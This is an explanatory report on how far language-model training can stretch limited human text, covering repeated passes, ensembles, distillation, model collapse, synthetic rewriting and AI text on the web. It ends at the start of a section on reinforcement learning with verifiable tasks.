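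An outside check on synthetic data is limited by the information it is based on. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated training on samples filtered by a verifier, in the simple case of linear regression. Filtering improved the estimates at first, but in the long run they converged on the information already built into the verifier. If the verifier was biased, training moved the model away from the truth. The verifier must also stay independent of the model, because one that learns from the model's own output is no longer an outside source of information.

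The inequality therefore limits what can be learned about the world from a fixed body of data. This matters little in mathematics, programming and games, where the rules are known and most of the difficulty is in working out their consequences, but it matters more in medicine or materials science, where progress often depends on new measurements.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Some facts follow no pattern. A stranger's name and occupation reveal almost nothing about their birthday, so a learner that has never seen the date can only guess, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call such facts arbitrary and contrast them with systematic facts, such as the results of arithmetic, which a model can work out without having seen them.

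*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) turns this into a bound that holds for any learning algorithm. The bound depends on how many questions appear exactly once in the training data, which indicates how many never appear. If 200 out of 1,000 questions in a random sample occur only once, roughly 20 per cent of future questions will not be in the sample. When the answers are arbitrary, a better algorithm cannot work out the missing ones. A model can avoid errors by saying that it doesn't know, but it still won't have the answer.

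This limit is real, but it applies to fewer facts than it seems to, because a model can use general skills to find or work out some missing facts without more examples of them. For instance, no pattern in the training data would reveal when a new pharmacy closes on Sundays, but a model with internet access can look it up. Other missing facts follow from recorded ones. Even if no document states which day of the week a person was born on, a model can work it out from the date and a calendar.

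If two strangers talked on a bridge in 1850 and no trace of their conversation survives, no model will ever learn what they said, even with more computing power and better algorithms. But no person can learn it either, so missing facts like this do not prevent AI from matching or exceeding human abilities.

The missing facts most likely to slow progress are ones that nobody has recorded yet but somebody could. For example, a model could use a new drug's chemistry and earlier trials to estimate the risk that it damages the liver after a year of use, but if that evidence is inconclusive, someone has to give the drug to patients and wait. The obstacle is the time and money this takes, which can be considerable.

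Unrecorded facts and the data processing inequality thus both imply that, in principle, neither people nor machines can learn a fact about the world without some observation that bears on it. This limit does not imply that learning a skill must take trillions of tokens, or that existing text has already yielded most of what a learner could get from it.

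## Experiments on getting more from the same text

Researchers can measure how much more a model could learn from existing text by fixing the amount of text and varying the number of passes over it, the model's size and how they train it. The results have become more favourable since 2023, largely because the first experiments used training settings meant for plentiful text.

### What a repeated token is worth

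Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They assumed that each extra pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. Adding up the passes gives the effective data, meaning the amount of new text that would have been equally useful:

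D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats (one fewer than the number of epochs), and R* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose their value. The best fit was R* = 15.4. Four epochs mean three repeats, so:

D′ = U + 15.4 U × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.7 U

Four passes over a trillion tokens are therefore worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 trillion new ones. In a direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

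| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the distinct text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 16.1 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

The formula implies that repeated text can be worth at most 1 + R*, or 16.4, times the distinct text, however much compute a developer uses on repetition. It also wrongly implies that repetition never does harm. In some of the runs, too many passes made the loss rise. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of those runs out of the fit because they expected better training settings to prevent the problem.

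### Why too much repetition does harm

Training a model on the same pages many times leads to overfitting. The model starts to learn details, such as the exact wording of one article, that do not help it predict other text. Its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best way to train when text is fixed and compute is unlimited. The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, or about 1,600 novels' worth. The standard recipe is to repeat the text and enlarge the model, but both steps eventually made results worse. A model with 300 million parameters overfitted after too many passes. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. The lowest loss from this recipe was 3.75.

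Their main remedy was weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up, which favours patterns that recur over details from one passage. Developers usually set the strength of weight decay to 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual level. Once Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay together with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the number of passes, larger models always did better. With N in billions of parameters, the losses followed:

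L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

A single model of unlimited size would therefore reach a loss of 3.43. The formula predicts a loss of about 3.47 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, so enlarging it further would lower the loss only slightly.

### Averaging several models

Ensembling lowered the loss further. In this method, a developer trains several models separately on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different document order, then averages their predictions. Averaging reduces mistakes specific to one model but not mistakes they all share.

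Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, worked this out for a simplified kind of model. If S is the expected squared error of one model and X is the expected product of two models' errors on the same input, then an ensemble of K models has an error of:

X + (S − X)/K

In this analysis, S − X grows roughly with the square root of training time during long training, while X stays bounded. A larger ensemble divides S − X by a larger number, so each member can usefully train for longer. But X includes errors caused by the limited dataset, which adding more models can't remove.

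Kim and colleagues had already seen this pattern in language models. They estimated that an unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would reach a loss of 3.34 if each used the settings best for a single model. The estimate fell to 3.27 with more passes and weaker weight decay, which made each model overfit somewhat more. The lowest estimate came from letting both the number of models and their size grow without limit.

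| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best result | 3.75 |
| One regularised model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited ensemble, settings tuned for one model | 3.34 |
| Unlimited ensemble, settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17, a figure extrapolated to an ensemble of infinitely many models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. They had already chosen the best model size for the standard recipe, so this saving is separate from the roughly sevenfold saving that the Chinchilla law allows for enlarging a model.

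An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every request. Distillation reduces the compute needed by training one small model, the student, on the output of a stronger teacher. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of the same size. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

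A student also improved on its teacher when the teacher was a single model of the same size. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the student also trained on the original text, and the teacher had not extracted everything in it. The benefit seems to be a form of ensembling. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that this kind of distillation does not improve the limit of a large ensemble, but rewriting the text with a model does.

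The same methods worked on a more practical problem, when Kim and colleagues further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a finished Meta model, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three maths tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because the larger run used its original settings. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text had by itself raised the 4-billion-token run's score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and might have improved the larger run too.

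### Larger models or more passes

A developer with fixed text and limited compute must choose between a larger model and more passes over the text. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most of the extra compute into passes. Lovelace and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes.

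Their law counts repeated tokens at full value and adds a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P · R · N/U

The last term is the penalty, and P measures how readily a training method overfits. In a more accurate version, the penalty grows as R^1.7, so doubling the repeats more than triples it. Beyond a certain budget, more passes raise the loss, and compute is better used on a larger model.

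Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. For each of three scaling laws, they found the model size and number of passes with the lowest predicted loss, then trained that model. They compared the results by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as one choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table's three middle columns are calculated from the more accurate version of their law.

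| Law used to choose | Parameters and epochs | Size term | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Measured perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 700 million, 10 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 20.44 |
| Effective data (2023) | 950 million, 7 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty (2026) | 2.2 billion, 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 17.73 |

The largest model processed the fewest tokens, so its data term is the highest, but its smaller size term and overfitting penalty more than make up for this.

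The disagreement with the 2023 law comes mostly from how Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it. Their full law also discounts parameters beyond the number that suits the distinct text, with a constant that sets how fast the extra ones lose value. They took the underlying Chinchilla constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' results, although their models used a different tokeniser and training program. Those constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation in loss among their single-epoch runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs, the figure rose to 99 per cent. The discount on extra parameters almost disappeared, because it had been compensating for the poor fit of the original constants, and the advice reversed.

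One result still supports the older advice. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, with 25 billion distinct tokens, a model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law called for reached a lower loss than the larger model. Lovelace and colleagues tested their advice on at most 500 million distinct tokens, so the best balance at larger scales is uncertain.

Their results help explain why Kim and colleagues needed so much weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 removed most of the overfitting penalty, but it also made the loss worse in single-epoch training at every budget, so developers with plenty of new text had little reason to use it. With 250 million distinct tokens, the higher value was better only above about 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

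### Hiding part of the text

Diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in a passage, while ordinary language models learn to predict the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets a different exercise each time it sees the same page. In 2025, Ni et al. and Prabhudesai et al. both reported that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when both trained repeatedly on the same limited text.

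Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that most of this advantage came from weak settings for the ordinary models. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. This last gap doesn't clearly show that the ordinary model was better, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is only an upper limit on its true loss. The two were also close at the other sizes tested, 140 million and 664 million parameters.

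Xu and colleagues added token hiding to ordinary training by having their model predict the next token twice, once from the normal text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden. With strong weight decay already in place, this still lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, which they estimate is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. The gains on other tests are harder to interpret. The largest was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45 to 55 per cent, but guessing would score 50.

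Xu and colleagues also proposed a scaling law for this setting:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ sets how sharply the model changes from being limited by its size to being limited by its text. Under this law, as under the one from Videau and colleagues, larger models can gain more from extra text, as they did in the experiments. Xu and colleagues fitted this law and the Chinchilla law to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used both to predict the results of runs with 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the new law and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law.

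### A contest with unlimited compute

In 2026 the research company Q Labs turned the problem into a public contest called Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text and may use as much compute as they like, and the lowest loss wins. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This tenfold improvement in data efficiency took a few weeks of work.

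By June the figure was 12.9. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reduced the training needed for an ensemble by saving many copies of a model during one long run. They repeatedly raised the learning rate, which pushes the model away from its current solution, then lowered it and saved a copy. Each new copy also learned from the predictions of the one before. A final step used a small set of unseen text to decide how much weight each copy gets. After about 56 passes, this method matched an ordinary ensemble that had used 256.

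The contest's multiples are not comparable with the 5.17 from Kim and colleagues, because the contest uses a weaker reference model. Mandal and colleagues report that their 1.8-billion-parameter model reaches a loss of 3.80 after one normal pass and 3.37 after four. On the contest's scale, those results are already worth 2.3 and 4.0 times the text, so everything beyond four normal passes multiplied the saving by about 3.2.

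That last factor took a lot of computation. The record run made 960 passes, so it processed 96 billion tokens to match a reference model trained on 1.29 billion. Each token also took more computation than usual, because the model ran a third of its layers five times. Each answer requires running many copies of the model, although Mandal and colleagues suggest distilling them into one.

### How much time the gains buy

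If demand for text grows 2.4-fold a year, a fivefold saving postpones a shortage by:

ln 5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.8 years

At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 3.7-fold growth, the saving delays the shortage by only 1.2 years. The forecast by Villalobos and colleagues already triples the value of the available text to allow for repetition, so the Slowrun saving can't be added to it in full. The saving that Kim and colleagues found can be added, because their standard recipe already repeats the text. That would move the forecast's median date from 2028 to around 2030.

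Developers may not have enough compute to get the full data saving by then. The five-model ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming 16 passes for each model. A single pass over the same text at 20 tokens per parameter would take about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, or 11,000 times less. With 100 trillion distinct tokens, the same ratio would imply a training run of about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from the level of Grok 4, runs of that size would arrive in about 2032. Methods that need less compute, like the one from Mandal and colleagues, could bring the date forward. Developers can also get part of the saving with much less compute, since four passes take four times as much as one.

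The savings also might not hold at that scale. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar saving each time, but 100 trillion tokens is about 60,000 times more. Any extrapolation that far depends on the fitted formula. With unlimited text, Kim and colleagues' formulas level off at a loss of about 1.9, while Xu and colleagues' formula levels off at 0.3, although both groups fitted them to the same kind of web text.

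Most of these results are also measured in loss. The models with lower loss generally scored higher on other tests. Kim and colleagues chose their best recipes before looking at any test scores, which makes their 9 per cent average improvement more convincing. But those tests, like Slowrun's, consist of simple science and common-sense questions. The maths experiment is better evidence of useful skill, though it started from a model already trained on a huge amount of text.

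A single fivefold improvement only postpones the shortage. To keep up with demand, methods would have to become 2.4 times more data-efficient every year. The Slowrun record rose from 10 to 12.9 in about three months, which equals roughly 2.8-fold a year, but three months is a short time and some of the gain came from using more compute.

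## Experiments on training with machine-written text

Language models write far faster than people do, so a shortage of human text would matter little if models could learn as much from machine-written text. In 2023 and 2024, several experiments suggested that training on such text severely degrades models. Yet the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes generating over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text to train one family of models. The early experiments mostly trained models on their own unchecked output, while developers now use models to rewrite documents that people wrote.

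### How a model collapses

Suppose adult heights follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a spread (standard deviation) of 10 cm. Someone measures ten people and fits a bell curve to the results. They then draw ten imaginary heights from that curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat the process. Every curve after the first is based only on heights drawn from the previous curve.

Each estimate of the variance, which is the square of the spread, is right on average. But the errors multiply, and multiplied errors tend to shrink a number. If one generation overestimates the variance by 20 per cent and the next underestimates it by 20 per cent, the result is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the original. With M samples in each generation, the typical spread after n generations is roughly:

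σₙ ≈ σ · e^(−n/(2(M−1)))

| Samples per generation | Typical spread after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 cm | 0.04 cm |
| 100 | 9.5 cm | 6.0 cm |
| 1,000 | 10.0 cm | 9.5 cm |

The mean drifts too, because nothing pulls it back towards 170 cm. With ten samples per generation, it typically moves by about 10 cm in ten generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that for any fixed sample size the variance eventually falls to zero, while the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. As the table shows, the variance can take a very long time to fall when samples are large.

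Rare cases disappear first. If one document in 1,000 discusses a certain disease, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. A model trained on that sample can't write about the disease, so the topic never comes back. After ten generations of models, the chance that the topic has disappeared is about 84 per cent.

Larger samples reduce this kind of error but not errors in the model itself. A single bell curve fitted to the heights of adults and toddlers together will predict many people of in-between height, however many people are measured. The next generation of the model then learns from those predicted heights as if they were real measurements.

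### Replacing the data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. The model then generated a continuation for each 64-token block of the articles, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations.

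When each new dataset completely replaced the old one, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits that had different-coloured tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles, the damage was minor.

The result appeared in *Nature* and is still the usual evidence that AI models will get worse as they train on their own output. But the experiment's conditions were severe. The models produced text using beam search, which looks for highly probable text and so discards unusual wording. The harsher version of the experiment also removed all the human text after the first generation, which does not happen on the web.

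In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on TinyStories and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model either on the new dataset alone or on the new dataset plus all the earlier data. The table gives the models' loss on the original kind of story.

| Model | First generation | Fourth generation, data replaced | Fourth generation, data added |
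|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Keeping the old data makes the dataset larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried replacing the data with an equally large set of only synthetic stories. The smallest model still got worse, with a loss of 2.18. Collapse was much faster when sampling was less random. After ten generations of replacement, the same model had a loss of 2.91 with ordinary sampling and 9.85 with sampling that strongly favoured probable words, which suggests that beam search worsened the earlier result.

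Each model made one pass over its dataset, so the models with more data also trained for longer. The longer training could explain the improvement in the last column even if the synthetic stories contained nothing new.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explained the difference with a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If the old data is kept, the data from generation i makes up only 1/i of the total and adds only 1/i² as much squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the error from the original data alone.

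| Generations | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 1.64 |

The second generation in the "replaced" column would have an error of 2. This agrees with an older statistical result, cited in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), that estimates from one round of synthetic data have twice the variance of estimates from the real data. Adding data keeps the error bounded, but in this simple case it never beats training on the original data alone, as one would expect from the data processing inequality.

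Keeping the original data worked less well for images. In an experiment with photographs of faces, the error still rose slowly, and glasses disappeared from the generated faces. Such damage can be hard to see in the average loss because rare details contribute little to it.

### Whether a small share does harm

Later in 2024, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), argued that mixing real and synthetic data does not solve the problem. In their simplest case, a model with d adjustable numbers learns from n examples, and its error is about:

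σ² · d/n + p² · c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic source is from the truth. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, because every synthetic example repeats the same mistake. Error therefore stops falling at p²c² unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Dohmatob and colleagues warned that even a 1 per cent synthetic share could be enough to stop larger training sets from improving performance.

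The formula also shows how small that effect would be. If σ² and c² are both 1, which counts as very poor synthetic data in the paper, a 1 per cent share of synthetic data leaves an error of 0.0001. The first term doesn't fall that low until the model has 10,000 examples per parameter. A 30 per cent share leaves an error of 0.09, which exceeds the first term beyond about 11 examples per parameter.

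In Dohmatob and colleagues' test on language, a 124-million-parameter model learned more slowly from children's stories when another model of the same size had written some of them. The researchers expected improvement to stop altogether with enough data, but for mixtures of real and synthetic stories they inferred this from theory.

A much larger study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), found that some synthetic text helps. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared raw web pages with three kinds of text written by Mistral 7B, an open model: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new "textbooks" on topics taken from the web.

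A mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds raw web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than raw pages alone at the larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was around 30 per cent. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on raw pages alone. The textbooks did worse than the rewritten pages. On their own they gave notably higher loss than raw pages, and a mixture with two thirds textbooks also gave higher loss. A mixture with one third textbooks gave lower loss than raw pages, but only after about 20 billion tokens.

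Kang and colleagues also estimated the loss each mixture would approach with unlimited data and model size. Raw web pages alone had the highest estimated loss, and the mixture with one third clear rewrites had the lowest. This is evidence against the idea that every fixed share of synthetic text raises this loss.

The likely reason is that Dohmatob and colleagues' theory assumes real data is a perfect sample of what the model will face in tests. But unfiltered web pages are full of broken sentences and boilerplate, so rewriting them can remove more error than it adds. This explanation is incomplete, because Kang and colleagues found that raw pages matched the test material's word frequencies better than synthetic text did. They also trained their models on synthetic text for only one round, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of many rounds.

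Theoretical work has narrowed the dispute about what happens over many rounds of training. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a common way of fitting models stays accurate if data accumulates, even as the share of real data approaches zero. Each round needs enough samples, but that number has to grow only slowly with the number of rounds. The paper also constructs artificial cases that violate the assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even when all data is kept. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that some earlier proofs showed a fixed share of real data to be sufficient to prevent collapse, and that people had misread them as showing it was necessary.

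So the 2024 results are compatible. Models get worse if they are trained only on their predecessors' output, but usually don't if the original data stays in the mixture. Synthetic text with a consistent error can limit accuracy, but how much depends on the size of the error and how good the alternative is.

### Rewriting documents on purpose

A rewriting pipeline starts with a real document, such as a plumber's forum post on how to fix a dripping tap. If the post passes a quality filter, a language model rewrites it as a tutorial, a table or a set of questions and answers. A second filter may discard rewrites that are much too long or stray from the original. The developer mixes the remaining rewrites with ordinary documents.

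Rewriting web text keeps much of its variety, because each rewrite starts from something a different person wrote. A model asked to write a textbook from only a topic has to supply the content itself and tends to repeat the same themes. Format matters too, because conversation is a major use of language models but makes up only 2.7 per cent of web text, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI.

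In the *BeyondWeb* comparisons with other synthetic datasets, the training mix was 40 per cent synthetic text and 60 per cent RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. With DatologyAI's rewrites as the synthetic part, a model with 8 billion parameters needed 23 billion tokens to match the average test accuracy of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama alone, a 7.7-fold reduction. But DatologyAI rewrote a selected set of good documents, so much of the reduction may come from the selection. Compared with Nemotron-Synth, Nvidia's synthetic dataset, which also drew on selected pages, the reduction was 2.7-fold. Neither figure includes the computation used for rewriting. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation.

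Training on rewritten text has spread quickly. *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using or benefiting from it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared prompts, rewriting models and source documents, then used the best combination to make an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. About 6.5 trillion of the 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's models were rewritten web text.

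These savings are mostly in training time rather than human text, because people still had to write the documents that were rewritten. To learn whether rewriting eases a shortage of human text, researchers have to fix the number of human documents and compare rewriting them with repeating them.

*BeyondWeb* reports that when human text was limited, having a model continue existing web pages improved accuracy only modestly over repeating those pages. Synthetic text designed to fill gaps in web content helped much more.

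### Is the gain only distillation?

If the rewriting model was trained on more data than the model in training, its rewrites may pass on facts and skills from that data, as in distillation. This helps a developer who is catching up, but it can't help the developer of the best model, who has no better model to use.

Some evidence suggests that the rewriter's knowledge matters little. DatologyAI found only marginal gains from rewriters with more than 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was a better rewriter than one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes worse.

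Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. In one experiment, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model on educational web pages and rewrites of such pages by SmolLM2, a small open model trained with about ten times as much compute as theirs. Their scaling law predicted that 32 per cent rewrites would be best, and that share did give a lower loss than the other three they tried (0, 50 and 100 per cent). The table gives the results in bits per byte, another measure of loss.

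| Test text | Human text only | 32% rewrites | The rewriter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4, a filtered web crawl | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Code in 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The new model beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, so a model can surpass the rewriter whose text it trains on. But on most of those ten, it would have beaten the rewriter even without training on rewrites. The rewrites helped most on sources where the rewriter had an advantage. The rewriter, SmolLM2, had trained on a lot of program code that the educational pages lacked, and code alone accounts for a third of the average improvement. Much of the gain in this experiment therefore looks like distillation.

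Their other experiment nearly removed that possibility. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter on a single pass through 5 billion tokens of human text, then had it rewrite the same text for a new model of the same size. The only outside help was 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, GLM-5.2, which taught the rewriter to follow instructions. These rewrites totalled 7 million tokens, about 0.14 per cent of the size of the human text.

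The rewrites still helped at every model size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. The best run with rewrites beat the best run on human text alone, even when the human-text run stopped before overfitting. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the mixture grew from 13 per cent when the compute budget allowed three passes over the data to 71 per cent when it allowed 24. On question answering, however, human text alone was better until the budget exceeded six passes.

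*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also avoids using a stronger model as a teacher. Its method finds pairs of related documents in the training set, trains a model to write one from the other, and then uses that model to write new documents from the whole collection. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives a research paper and the code that implements it as an example of such a pair. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way on up to a trillion tokens did consistently better than one that repeated its data. It achieved a significant fraction of the improvement that 20 times as much distinct human text would have brought.

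So rewriting is more than distillation, although the cleanest evidence comes from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. When the rewriter is as large as the model being trained, reading the source and writing a new version adds about four operations per parameter per token to the six needed for training, so each rewritten token requires 1.7 times as much compute as a human-written one. Roberts and colleagues compared rewriting with plain repetition, not with the ensembles that Kim and colleagues used, so the savings from the two methods may overlap.

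### What a rewrite can add

Suppose a local history page mentions that a bridge opened in 1932 and, several paragraphs later, that it closed in 1981. A rewrite might add a question about how long the bridge was open, with the answer, 49 years. That number isn't on the original page, and a model trained on the rewrite no longer has to connect two distant sentences to find it. The rewrite might also drop the page's advertisements and put the dates in a table. Each version gives the model another way to learn the same content, which makes it harder to memorise one wording.

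If a page about a bridge doesn't name the bridge's designer, a model rewriting the page can't get the name from it. If the model adds a name, it either learned the name from another document or made it up. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining can combine facts from several documents, but those facts must already be in the collection.

Rewriting therefore partly relieves a shortage of text and is often a good remedy for a shortage of high-quality text, but it does much less to fill gaps in what the text covers. A model can turn the plumber's forum post into a tutorial, but if the plumber never mentioned how tightly to turn the valve, even a thousand tutorials made from the post will either omit that detail or contain guesses.

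### AI text on the open web

Developers choose which documents to rewrite, but they don't control how much AI-written text other people publish. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for errors in AI-text detection. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

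AI text is more common at the edge of the web's network of links than at its centre. The share was 11.6 per cent on the few hundred most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5 per cent on small business and personal sites at the edge. Government and university sites also had less than commercial ones. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less AI text, though still some.

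Discarding every affected page would bring a shortage of text forward by only about four months, assuming those pages hold a proportionate 24 per cent of the usable text and demand grows 2.4-fold a year. The true effect is probably smaller, since many of the pages are additions to the web and others are human writing polished with AI.

There is little direct evidence on whether this text has harmed newer models. Visokay and colleagues measured how common it is, but not how it affects models trained on it. Myakala and Namburi (2026), in *SynthSentry*, found no loss of accuracy in models trained further on contaminated text, but their test was small and used text only one generation removed from human writing. Models have kept improving as the share of AI text has grown, which rules out a catastrophic loss, but developers' improvements to methods and filters over the same years could have hidden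 a modest one.

The controlled experiments give some reason to think machine-written text has done little harm so far. The web accumulates text more than it replaces it, and Kang and colleagues found that even textbooks a model wrote from scratch did no lasting harm when they made up a third of the training data. But these experiments measured average loss. Rare knowledge disappears first in a collapse, and losing it barely changes the average. Information about a disease that affects one person in a million could fade from a model's training data without noticeably changing any of the scores in these studies.

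Roberts and colleagues kept only pages that Common Crawl had collected before 2023, to limit the AI text in the data they treated as human-written. This works for grammar, history and most of science, but older pages don't cover anything that happened after 2022. Developers who want current knowledge therefore have to use newer pages and separate the human writing from the AI text.

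## Training on tasks whose answers can be checked

For some tasks, a computer can check whether a model's output is good. It can run a program, compare the answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or check every step of a proof. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses such checks to produce training data that no person wrote, and this data can be better than the model's usual output. A model that rewrites a page about a bridge has no such check for the facts it adds.

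### How practice produces data

A verifier is a program, test or judge that scores a model's attempts at a task. An RL environment combines a set of tasks with a verifier and the tools the model needs. A programming environment might contain a copy of a real project with a bug, a terminal for editing and running files, and tests that fail until the bug is fixed.

Suppose a model solves a certain maths problem 2 per cent of the time and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt. During training, it attempts the problem 200 times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random, and about four reach the right answer. The model generates a million tokens in total, of which about 20,000 belong to correct solutions. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* accordingly describes RL as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers use compute to find the good data.

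The simplest method would train the model on the four correct solutions and discard the rest. A popular method called GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed, also uses the failures. It gives each attempt a weight:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

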